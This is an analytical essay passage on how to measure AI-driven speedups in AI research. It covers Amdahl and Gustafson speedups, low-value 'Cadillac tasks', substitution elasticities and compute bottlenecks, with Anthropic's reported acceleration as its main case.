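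One possible explanation is that laboratories have balanced the two inputs. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its crop, while a hundred times the water would add little. They reply that computing power in machine learning has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, so the field cannot have been balanced all along. The reply is weaker than it looks because the growth took more than a decade and laboratories changed their methods as it happened. SlowCorp has to use methods that evolved for a company with far more labour. A field that had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints would have automated its sweeps long ago and would lose less.

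Greenblatt and Lifland also ask readers to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans, with researchers no better than the human median. If the aliens ran the same thought experiment, their automated company would resemble an ordinary human one, which humans know is not near a limit. Without independent evidence about where the limit lies, humans have no more reason than the aliens to think they have reached it. This is a fair argument against assuming a limit, but measurements of how research responds to extra labour would override it.

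So the argument carries over to adding labour, but it supports only the modest claim that more labour should help, not anything like proportional gains. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the workers for 50 times as long, or 2,500 times the labour before counting its quality, and Greenblatt's best guess is that it progresses 20 times faster. SlowCorp has 250 times less labour and progresses perhaps 10 times more slowly. In the thought experiment, every kind of research labour also improves, while a coding tool improves mainly one.

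It holds chip time fixed, which makes it harsher than reality in one respect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. A company that does so can run more of the experiments its researchers think of.

### Fixed goals and open ones

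The main objection is that some goals have a fixed size. Suppose a training run needs four weeks of coding and then eight weeks on the chips. A tool that makes the coding five times faster cuts the total from 12 weeks to 8.8, a speedup of 1.36. If the engineers use the weeks they save to run 50 extra experiments, the model is not ready any sooner. Amdahl's law applies here, and counting the extra experiments as a gain in speed would be a mistake.

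A defender of the larger workload can concede this and still say that most research goals are not fixed. A goal is fixed when people know in advance which steps will complete it. Moving a program to a new framework, reproducing a published result, fixing the fault that has stopped a run and carrying out the safety tests that a release requires are all at least roughly fixed. Finding a better training method and explaining why a model behaves as it does are open goals, because no particular number of experiments completes them.

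Many projects mix the two. A weather forecast has a fixed deadline but no fixed level of accuracy, and a training run due to start in March is similar. Extra experiments cannot make the run start earlier, but if they finish before it starts, they can improve the method it uses. Other projects have a fixed target that nobody knows how to reach, such as matching today's best model with half the chip time. Extra experiments can help these projects finish sooner, because most of the time goes into finding a method that works, and a wider search may find one earlier. The objection therefore applies more to the known steps of a project than to projects with a deadline or a target as such.

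### What the view predicts

If the larger workload is itself the gain, the value of the work should rise nearly as much as the scaled speedup. The week with 50 experiments tests this, since its scaled speedup of 4.0 means it should produce close to four times the value of the original week, even though the researcher spends only 12 minutes on each result. The week with 25 experiments can't test it, because the researcher does the same mixture of coding and reading as before, only more of it, and both laws give a speedup of 2.5.

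Standard economic models predict a smaller gain than Gustafson's formula. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies about the value of a researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. The simplest version assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that only coding gets faster, and that they still spend half their time on it. Value is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so it rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. For the same researchers, this is between Amdahl's fixed-work speedup of about 1.8 and Gustafson's scaled speedup of 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5.

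Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for the rest of the work. When it substitutes very easily, researchers spend 95 percent of their time coding and value rises by a factor of 3.1, compared with a scaled speedup of about 4. With an eightfold rise in code, value matches the scaled speedup only if code can replace thinking, reading and everything else without loss, which few people who have done research would believe.

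Returns diminish smoothly in the models, which leave out part of the case for the larger workload: projects that become possible all at once and rare discoveries that outweigh everything else. To close the gap between 2.8 and 4.5, such projects and discoveries would have to be frequent enough and valuable enough.

Laboratories could check this with records of which experiments led to changes in their released models. If the extra work is nearly all gain, the share of experiments that lead to such changes should hold nearly steady as the total rises, and runs that nobody would have done before AI should produce a proportionate share of the successes. The public evidence is much rougher. In the view's favour, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although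 Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Against it, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the company's progress at only about twice its earlier rate. Such polls are a poor measure of scaled speedup, and progress depends on more than labour, but a sixfold gap is still a lot to explain if the extra work is nearly all gain.

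## The case that much of the added work is worth less than it appears

Anthropic's staff felt 12 times faster while the company progressed about twice as fast, and part of that gap may come from how people count added work. When a researcher builds a dashboard in an afternoon, a scaled speedup counts the three weeks it would have taken by hand. Before the tool existed, though, the researcher could have spent three weeks on a dashboard and always chose other work. So the dashboard was presumably worth less than three weeks of that other work, and possibly far less.

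Cunningham and Whitfill generalize this reasoning in *Formal Uplift* (2026), a technical note for METR. If nobody chose to do a piece of work by hand, it was worth less than the time it would have taken, so counting those hours overstates its value. But the researcher did choose to give up an afternoon for the dashboard, so it was worth at least an afternoon of other work. Its value is between that afternoon and the three weeks it would have taken by hand, and a scaled speedup always uses the top of that range.

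### Three measures of uplift

The argument depends on keeping three quantities apart. For each kind of task, let t₀ be the hours one task takes without AI and t₁ the hours it takes with AI. Let x₀ be the number of such tasks a person did before AI, and x₁ the number the same person does now. The sign Σ means adding up over all kinds of task, and u(x) is the value of a set of tasks, measured in whatever the person is trying to maximise, such as profit or finished papers. Then

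Uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

Uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀).

New tasks need not involve AI. They are whatever people choose to do once they know AI is available.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks. METR illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. Without AI, the engineer writes four of each. AI then makes pull requests twice as fast to write but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day evenly between the two, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

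The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50 percent.

The day's value must have risen by at least 33 percent. With AI, the engineer could have produced a third more of everything in eight hours, or 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which would have been worth a third more than the old day's output. The engineer preferred four documents and eight pull requests, so the new day must be worth at least as much. The upper limit comes from the choice the engineer made before AI. Working by hand for eight hours, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new day's output, but preferred four of each. The old day was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the new day is worth at most 1.5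 times the old.

Value lies somewhere between the limits, depending on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. In METR's illustration, value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which makes the new day worth 41 percent more than the old one.

In a harder example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Value follows the same formula, so the engineer again spends half the day on each.

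| | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 of a pull request |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 h / 6 h: +33% | 8 h / 4.8 h: +67% |
| Uplift in value | √32 / √16: +41% | √16 / √3.2: +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 h / 8 h: +50% | 24 h / 8 h: +200% |

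The limits were close together when AI doubled the speed of pull requests, but at five times the speed they are so far apart that neither alone is much use to the engineer's employer.

The outer rows show the results from the two laws. Pull requests took half the day before AI, so Amdahl's formula, which uses time shares from before the tool, gives an uplift of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67 on the old tasks. They also take half the day with AI, so Gustafson's formula, which uses time shares from after the tool, gives an uplift of 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 on the new tasks. Shi's conversion cannot reconcile the two figures because they measure uplift on different sets of tasks.

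Economists faced the same problem when measuring the cost of living. Shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so a price index based on last year's shopping differs from one based on this year's. METR traces the inequalities to work on price indices by Konüs in 1924.

Studies of AI tools differ in the tasks they time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same job, making a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Participants could not raise the measured speedup by picking tasks that suit AI. By contrast, METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times from records of tasks its own staff had chosen to give a coding agent. That estimate covers new tasks, and only those where people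 expected the agent to help.

### Demand curves and Cadillac tasks

A demand curve for a task can show how often a person would do it depending on how long it takes. Suppose a researcher would run two ablations a month if each took four hours, four if each took three hours, six if each took two hours, and eight if each took one hour. A tool then cuts the time per ablation from four hours to one.

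The two ablations the researcher already ran now take three hours less each, saving 6 hours. Counting all eight at the same rate gives 24 hours. But the seventh and eighth would not be worth running if they took two hours each, so neither can be worth more than two hours. Since each now takes one hour, the researcher gains at most one hour by running it, not the three included in the 24-hour total. Adding up the gains along the whole curve gives about 15 hours.

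On a graph with hours per ablation on the vertical axis and the number of ablations on the horizontal axis, those 15 hours are the area to the left of the demand curve between the old and new hours per ablation. The estimates of 6 and 24 hours are rectangles of the same height as that area. The 6-hour estimate is too small because its rectangle is only as wide as the old number of ablations, and the 24-hour estimate is too large because its rectangle is as wide as the new number.

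The wide rectangle overstates the gain most when the researcher did none of the task before. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares AI to a drop in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, while other car prices stay the same. Someone who used to drive a Toyota now drives a Cadillac, but has not gained the full difference between the old prices, because they were never willing to pay it. METR uses the term *Cadillac task* for work that people do only because AI made it quick, where the time saving is large but the value is small.

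METR gives figures for a typical case, an academic who makes a small website. With AI, the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week; by hand it would have taken 120 hours, 30 times as long. The week's work would therefore have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, an uplift on new tasks of 3.9. If the website is worth as much as five hours of the academic's ordinary work, the week produced 41 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of 2.5 percent. If the website would have taken 1,200 hours by hand, uplift on new tasks rises to 30.9, but the gain in value is still 2.5 percent. Cunningham and Whitfill therefore say that uplift on new tasks can overstate value by any factor.

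Similarly, one of the two began building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had already made apps much less work, but not little enough to be worth the trouble. This puts a tighter upper limit on the apps' value than the time they would have taken by hand. If an app would have taken two months by hand and a week with the earlier tools, its builder valued it at less than a week of work. Experiments could tighten these limits further. Cunningham suggests adding an artificial delay to each task, such as several minutes of CAPTCHAs, and watching which tasks people drop.

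Kwa lists examples from METR's own research: a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, a web page for watching long agent runs, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa also gives a minimum value for such work. Most people at METR do it less than 25 times faster than they would by hand. Someone who spends an hour on a task that would have taken 25 hours by hand must think it worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, so it is worth at least 4 percent of what the hours by hand suggest. This minimum is low, but it means the work is not pure waste if the person chose sensibly.

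Nobody knows how common Cadillac tasks are. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that they are common and that they partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, says this may be a better explanation than mismeasurement or slow adoption. METR's survey of technical workers offers less support for the idea. The median speed gain was 3 times and the value gain was 1.4 to 2 times, a smaller gap than METR had expected.

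### How easily one task replaces another

Between the two limits, the answer depends on how far people shift their time towards the faster task and what they lose by doing so. Cunningham gives a formula for the case where a tool speeds up one kind of work:

Output with the tool / output without it = ((1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)).

Here s is the share of time people spent on this work before they had the tool, and β is how many times faster the tool makes it. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily this work can replace other work. When ε is zero, the tasks are strict complements, like left and right shoes, and people need them in fixed proportions. When ε is 1, people spend the same share of their time on the faster work as before and get more of it done. (The formula is undefined at exactly 1, but it approaches β^s as ε approaches 1.) When ε is above 1, people move time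 towards the faster work because doing more of it makes up fairly well for doing less of the other work.

The value column shows the formula's results for a tool that makes tasks that took 10 percent of the old working time five times faster. The other columns follow from the same model.

| ε | Share of time on the faster work afterwards | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
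|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 2.2% | +8.7% | +8.7% | +8.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | +8.7% | +12.0% | +18.9% |
| 1 | 10% | +8.7% | +17.5% | +40.0% |
| 2 | 35.7% | +8.7% | +40.0% | +142.9% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 100% | +8.7% | +400% | +400% |

When tasks are strict complements, the mix of tasks never changes, so all three measures agree and Amdahl's figure is the whole gain. Uplift on new tasks overstates value most when the faster work can replace other work fairly well but not perfectly.

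A laboratory that starts measuring today can measure only current time shares. If the faster work takes 10 percent of current time, Gustafson's sum is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, a gain of 40 percent. That is correct if ε is 0, but the true gain is 17.5 percent if ε is 1 and 8.7 percent if ε is 2. The gain is so small at ε = 2 because a current share of 10 percent then implies that people used to spend about 2 percent of their time on this work.

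Knowing the time shares at both dates helps in estimating ε, because the ratio of time on the faster work to time on everything else changes by a factor of β^(ε−1). In the 40-hour week example, β is 5. The researcher who runs 25 experiments goes from 30 hours of coding and 10 of reading to 15 and 25. The ratio falls by a factor of five, from 3 to 0.6, so ε is 0 and the value of the week rises 2.5 times. The researcher who runs 50 experiments still spends 30 hours coding and 10 reading, so ε is 1 and the value rises 5^0.75, or about 3.3, times. Even if this researcher was right to read each result for only 12 minutes, the gain is less than the scaled speedup of 4.0.

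Data from Anthropic make the strictest form of complementarity unlikely. Kwa points out that if researchers spent half their time coding and needed code in fixed proportion to everything else, even an infinitely fast coding tool could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold. Some of that code may be padding, but three-quarters of it would have to be for the rise to fit within that limit. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. This modestly reduced the estimated gain in researchers' output, from 2.8 times to between 2.3 and 2.7, but the model assumes that people choose their tasks well and that a new line of code does as much as an old one.

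Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that would not otherwise get done, such as fact-checking, charts and literature reviews. Suppose a person spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review literature, and the reviews would have taken eight hours by hand. Counted in hours of work by hand, the person does almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. If the person also spent five minutes a day on literature before using ChatGPT, ε is 1 and the formula gives a gain of about 5 percent.

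However, ε may change as costs fall. Cunningham imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. Weighting the price cut by old spending suggests that people who bought almost no gold before gain almost nothing. But if they now spend 1 percent of their income on golden objects, those objects would have cost their entire income at the old price, and by that measure they appear almost twice as rich. Gold replaces steel and bronze only when it is very cheap, so its elasticity at the old price is a poor guide to its elasticity at the new one. There was likewise no demand for the personal apps through several cuts in cost, and then there was plenty.

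There is also no natural way to divide work into tasks. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of the tasks on a standard occupational list, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made this work five times faster. METR thinks the result is probably too high, even though using a list of old tasks should make it low. Within a category such as writing memos, people may have shifted towards memos that Claude writes quickly, and the fivefold speedup would not apply to the memos they used to write. Windfall Trust doubts this because the categories are already narrow and chatbots can do translation or writing from start to finish. This objection is weaker for AI research, where "running ablations" covers both changing one number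 in a file and rebuilding half a training system.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The lower limit on value relies on people choosing well once they have AI, and the upper limit relies on them having chosen well before they had it. Both also rely on constant returns, meaning that twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

The value of research need not rise in proportion to the amount of work. In the example where value rises by 41 percent, suppose instead that doubling all the work multiplies its value by only 1.41, as it might if most of the important questions already have answers. The gain is then 19 percent, less than the uplift on old tasks. If doubling the work quadruples its value, perhaps because a result is useless until every part is finished, the gain is 100 percent, more than the uplift on new tasks. Even Amdahl's figure can therefore overestimate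 the gain in value when returns diminish, and Gustafson's can underestimate it when returns increase.

According to Windfall Trust, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the economists' assumptions about value, and the economists replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. One of the definitions in *Formal Uplift* partly supports the economists. It measures value in time, by how many times as long a person would need without AI to produce something equally valuable in the best available way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly interprets Anthropic's claim of a fourfold uplift to mean that the company would be just as happy if its technical staff lost their AI tools and did four hours of work in every hour.

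Measured this way, uplift on old tasks is still a lower limit if the person has to match the value of the old day, and uplift on new tasks is still an upper limit if the person has to match the value of the new day. Without constant returns, however, these two standards can give different answers, so no single figure is guaranteed to lie between the limits.

People also need accurate beliefs about how much time AI saves them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. Suppose METR's engineer makes a similar mistake. Each pull request takes 1.2 hours with AI instead of one, but the engineer thinks it takes far less and switches to spending two hours on documents and six on pull requests. The engineer finishes two documents and five pull requests that day.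 Uplift is 0.91 on old tasks, 0.88 on new tasks and 0.79 in value. All three are losses, and uplift in value is below the other two, which were supposed to be its limits.

Tools have improved, and a general slowdown is now unlikely. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025, and the developers who had taken part before were 18 percent faster with AI, although the margin of error included a small slowdown. The inequalities now depend on whether people can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. Mistakes about how long tasks would have taken before AI can make the added work worth more than the inequalities imply. A researcher who thought an ablation would take ten hours, when it would have taken four, may have skipped it even though it was worth six hours of work.

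The assumption that people choose tasks for their value to the laboratory may be the hardest to defend. Kwa notes that writing code with AI is often more fun than writing it by hand, which could lead people to do too much of it. People could also use the saved time to rest. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Workers who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours.

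Cunningham and Whitfill's model can include the value of leisure to the worker, but the employer does not value that leisure in the same way. If METR's engineer writes the usual four documents and four pull requests in six hours and relaxes for the other two, uplift on old tasks is 33 percent, but the employer gets nothing extra.

However, the Korean result is weak evidence about AI laboratories. About half of the users had saved no time, and when people estimate small changes from memory, their errors alone can bring a correlation close to zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and working less hard does not obviously explain that. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, reported working nearly as long and producing considerably more.

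METR adds that people may take on a task to learn. A researcher who spends a day having agents build something useless may discover what to delegate next month. The day's output then understates what the laboratory gained.

### Work that people wanted but could not do

Defenders of the larger workload can reply that people left much valuable work undone because they lacked the skills or the money. Willison (2025) quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who expects most future AI use to go on "things we don't even do today as workers". Levie's examples include reviewing contracts that nobody would otherwise have reviewed and medical research that would not otherwise have led to a discovery.

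The argument only sets an upper limit on a project's value. A project that was worth less than six months of a good researcher's time may still have been worth five months, which is a lot. It is therefore a mistake to treat work below the limit as nearly worthless.

Missing skills cause a bigger problem, because they affect whose hours one counts. Suppose a biologist who cannot program wants an image analysis tool that would take 500 hours to learn to write, but would take a software engineer only 40. If the biologist decides not to write it, the tool is worth less than 500 hours of the biologist's time, but it could easily be worth 100. METR's study of agent records estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, as such studies usually do. Applied to the biologist, that method would credit the tool with 40 hours and understate its value.

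A lack of money may also have kept a laboratory from doing a project it badly wanted, for example because a grant didn't cover a programmer. Some work also benefits people other than those who would have to do it. Andrew Hall complains that nobody ever updates old papers, but this more plausibly reflects academic career incentives than whether the updates are useful. In the model, value means value to whoever decides how to spend the time, so a researcher's past neglect of a task is poor evidence of its worth to everyone else.

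METR's repeat of its developer experiment gives some idea of how people behave when they have the skills to work without AI. It paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and knew their own code, so they could have done the work by hand. They did not think it worth the time, as Cunningham and Whitfill would predict. But some may have been putting the tasks off until they could use AI again, in which case the tasks were not necessarily worth little.

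Researchers at a leading AI company are much more like these developers than like the biologist. They can program, and their employers spend heavily on research, so when they left an idea alone for years, they probably thought other work was worth more. The reply is stronger for studies that would have come too late, because a laboratory's refusal to spend 26 weeks on a study does not show how much it would have valued the same results in five.

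## The case that compute and human attention limit what the added work yields

Every experiment needs chips to run on and someone to judge the result, and a coding tool supplies neither. Gustafson's condition is that the work the tool doesn't speed up stays the same size. This nearly held at Sandia, but it often fails in research. Fifty ablations of similar size need about five times as much chip time and careful reading as ten. Even if every added experiment is worth running, the laboratory can run short of chips or attention long before it runs short of code.

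### A workload that grows until the chips run out

Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, analysed a limit of this kind in parallel computers. Gustafson let a problem grow until it filled the time available. Sun and Ni let it grow until it filled the computer's memory. Let G be the factor by which the parallel work grows when a job moves from one processor to N, and let s and p be the serial and parallel shares of the original job, as in Amdahl's formula. Then

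Memory-bounded speedup = (s + pG) / (s + pG/N).

The numerator is the time one processor would need for the enlarged job, and the denominator is the time N processors need. If G is 1, the job doesn't grow and the formula becomes Amdahl's. If G equals N, the denominator adds up to 1 and the result is Gustafson's s + pN.

Memory left the work a lot of room to grow on the machines that Sun and Ni had in mind. Each processor had its own memory, so N processors had N times as much. In many matrix calculations, the work grows faster than the data. Multiplying two matrices by the ordinary method takes eight times as many steps when the matrices fill four times as much memory. G is then larger than N, and the speedup is higher than Gustafson's. Sun and Ni thought G was unlikely to be smaller than N.

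In a research laboratory, G can easily be smaller, because a coding tool adds no chips and the agents need chips of their own. The laboratory's budget for experiment compute then determines G. In the 40-hour example, s is 0.25, p is 0.75 and N is 5. If the chips allow 20 experiments a week, twice the old number, and reading takes 10 hours in total, the speedup is (0.25 + 0.75 × 2)/(0.25 + 0.75 × 2/5), or about 3.2. This is between Amdahl's 2.5 and Gustafson's 4.0.

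Even 3.2 overstates the tool's benefit. The researcher finishes the 20 experiments in 22 hours and has no chips to run more in the remaining 18 hours. Over the week, the laboratory completes twice as many experiments as before, and it would complete no more if the tool made coding 50 times faster.

Experiments also compete with other work for chips. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that the final training run for a named model comes at the end of a long and expensive process. Before it starts, companies use compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Companies also need chips to serve paying customers.

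### Labour and compute in one formula

The memory-bounded formula treats the chip budget as a hard limit. In practice, researchers with plenty of time and few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, so extra labour still helps, though less than it would with extra chips. Greenblatt proposed a formula for this in the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's claim of a fourfold uplift:

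Research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Progress here means how fast a laboratory improves its algorithms. Compute means the compute used for experiments, and labour means how fast the staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking. A tool that makes only coding four times faster therefore doesn't make labour four times more productive.

If labour becomes four times more productive and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If compute also grows fourfold, progress is four times faster, because the exponents add to 1. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour and compute, in either order. The choice makes a large difference when compute grows more slowly than labour productivity.

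| Labour | Experiment compute | Progress, labour exponent 0.3 | Progress, labour exponent 0.55 | Progress, labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | unchanged | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | unchanged | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

In this formula, labour can make up for a lack of chips without limit. Sceptics doubt that, because machine learning is empirical and learning what works requires running experiments. Tom Davidson puts the objection in economic terms in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay that goes on to argue against it. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, ε, is below 1, the rate of progress has a ceiling while compute stays fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2^(ε/(1 − ε)) times the starting rate.

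| ε | Labour 4 times | Labour 30 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | no ceiling |

An estimate for American manufacturing puts ε at about 0.7, which would cap progress at around six times its present rate. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory and puts ε between roughly 0.83 and 1, mainly because a ceiling below about 30 times the present rate seems implausibly low to him. Since he infers ε mainly from his judgement about the ceiling, his range gives no independent evidence of where the ceiling is.

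In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt raises a better objection to low ceilings. The formula is symmetric, so it also limits what extra compute can achieve without more labour. Compute has grown far faster than labour since AlexNet, so laboratories may now be short of labour. Adding labour could then help far more than the table suggests, because the table assumes the two inputs are in balance today.

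The argument about ceilings matters less for present tools than it seems to. When labour becomes four times more productive, the values in the first column range only from 1.6 to 2.0. Even someone who accepts Davidson's high ceiling should expect a fixed stock of chips to cancel about half of a fourfold gain in labour productivity.

### Dividing the credit between AI and compute

Laboratories can add more chips. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that much of the share METR attributed to AI was due to compute.

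The argument uses Greenblatt's formula. A laboratory buys compute for experiments until the progress from one more unit no longer justifies the price. When AI makes labour more productive, each unit of compute brings more progress, so the laboratory buys more. If buying more doesn't raise the price of compute, and a given amount of progress is worth as much as before, the laboratory stops when the progress from one more unit has fallen back to its old level. In this formula, that happens when compute has grown by the same factor as labour productivity. If labour becomes K times more productive, the laboratory ends up with K times the compute and K times the progress.

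Labour contributes K^0.55 to that total and compute contributes K^0.45. Since the contributions multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that this split attributes 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute. Together these make up METR's 80 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is unexplained.

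Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument, however, is about the chips used to test ideas, not the compute used to train models. METR said only that it saw no significant bottleneck in this experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark.

Tadepalli accepts that forecast and explains it by saying that Anthropic can buy more compute. On this reading, compute limits research, but the company can afford to raise the limit. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very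 uncertain about them.

The most doubtful part of Tadepalli's argument is the constant price of compute, as the post itself concedes. Extra chips for experiments have to come from suppliers or from the company's own training runs and customers. Each additional chip is likely to cost more than the last, so the laboratory will buy fewer than the simple model implies. If compute grows by K^a instead of K, AI's share of the credit that it divides with compute is

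0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45a).

This is 55 percent when a is 1 and 100 percent when a is 0. To reach 80 percent, a must be about 0.3, which means the laboratory made less than a third of the adjustment that would have paid off at a constant price. Tadepalli calculates that the price of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for a laboratory to adjust so little. If labour and compute are harder to substitute than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the price quadruples with every doubling.

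Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to its researchers, but Tadepalli thinks it implausible that the company was still so far from the best allocation after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories did not reconsider every month how they allocate compute. A much larger labour exponent, such as 0.9, would also favour AI. But Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, this suggests a labour exponent below 0.55.

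All of this infers what Anthropic bought from what it had reason to buy. The company's total spending on compute has grown. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that total also covers training and serving customers. More importantly, Anthropic's compute was already growing fast before progress accelerated, and the earlier pace of progress depended on that growth. Only growth in experiment compute beyond the old trend can help explain the acceleration, and total spending can't show whether such growth occurred. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. Figures from before and after the acceleration would test Tadepalli's argument directly.

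Even if the company bought the extra chips, AI can still get the credit for them, because the company would not have bought them if AI had not made researchers productive enough for the extra experiments to be worth their price. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. With K at 4, AI alone multiplies progress by 2.1, the extra chips alone by 1.9, and the two together by 4. If AI disappeared and the company therefore stopped buying the extra chips, the whole gain would disappear, but if a government capped experiment compute at the old level, AI would still multiply progress by 2.1.

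So the right way to divide the credit depends on the decision. When forecasting how better models will affect a company that can buy chips freely, it makes sense to credit AI with the chip purchases it causes. Tadepalli is interested in regulation, where attributing the chips' contribution to AI would be a mistake because it would make a cap on research compute look much less effective than it is.

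The dispute also bears on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so labour productivity must rise by the square of the desired speedup. Cotra estimates that to double Anthropic's overall pace, AI had to make algorithms improve two to three times faster, which means making labour four to nine times more productive. Because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas, Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff reported in emoji polls.

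On these numbers, the staff may have judged their speed fairly well, and the shortage of chips explains most of the gap between 12 and 2. But Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If it grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli argues, an uplift of two to three times would have been enough at the start. The reported 12-fold speedup would then need another explanation, such as inflated answers or many Cadillac tasks.

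### How cheap labour can save chips

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 AI copies of every employee had joined their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, with enough extra chips to run the copies. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. However, a laboratory can use its new labour to get more out of the chips it has.

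Even so, the respondents guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. Thirtyfold speed alone would make progress 30^0.55, or about 6.5, times faster, and having 30 copies of everyone would add to that. The respondents were very unsure of their guesses, and the interviewers had recruited them through their own professional networks.

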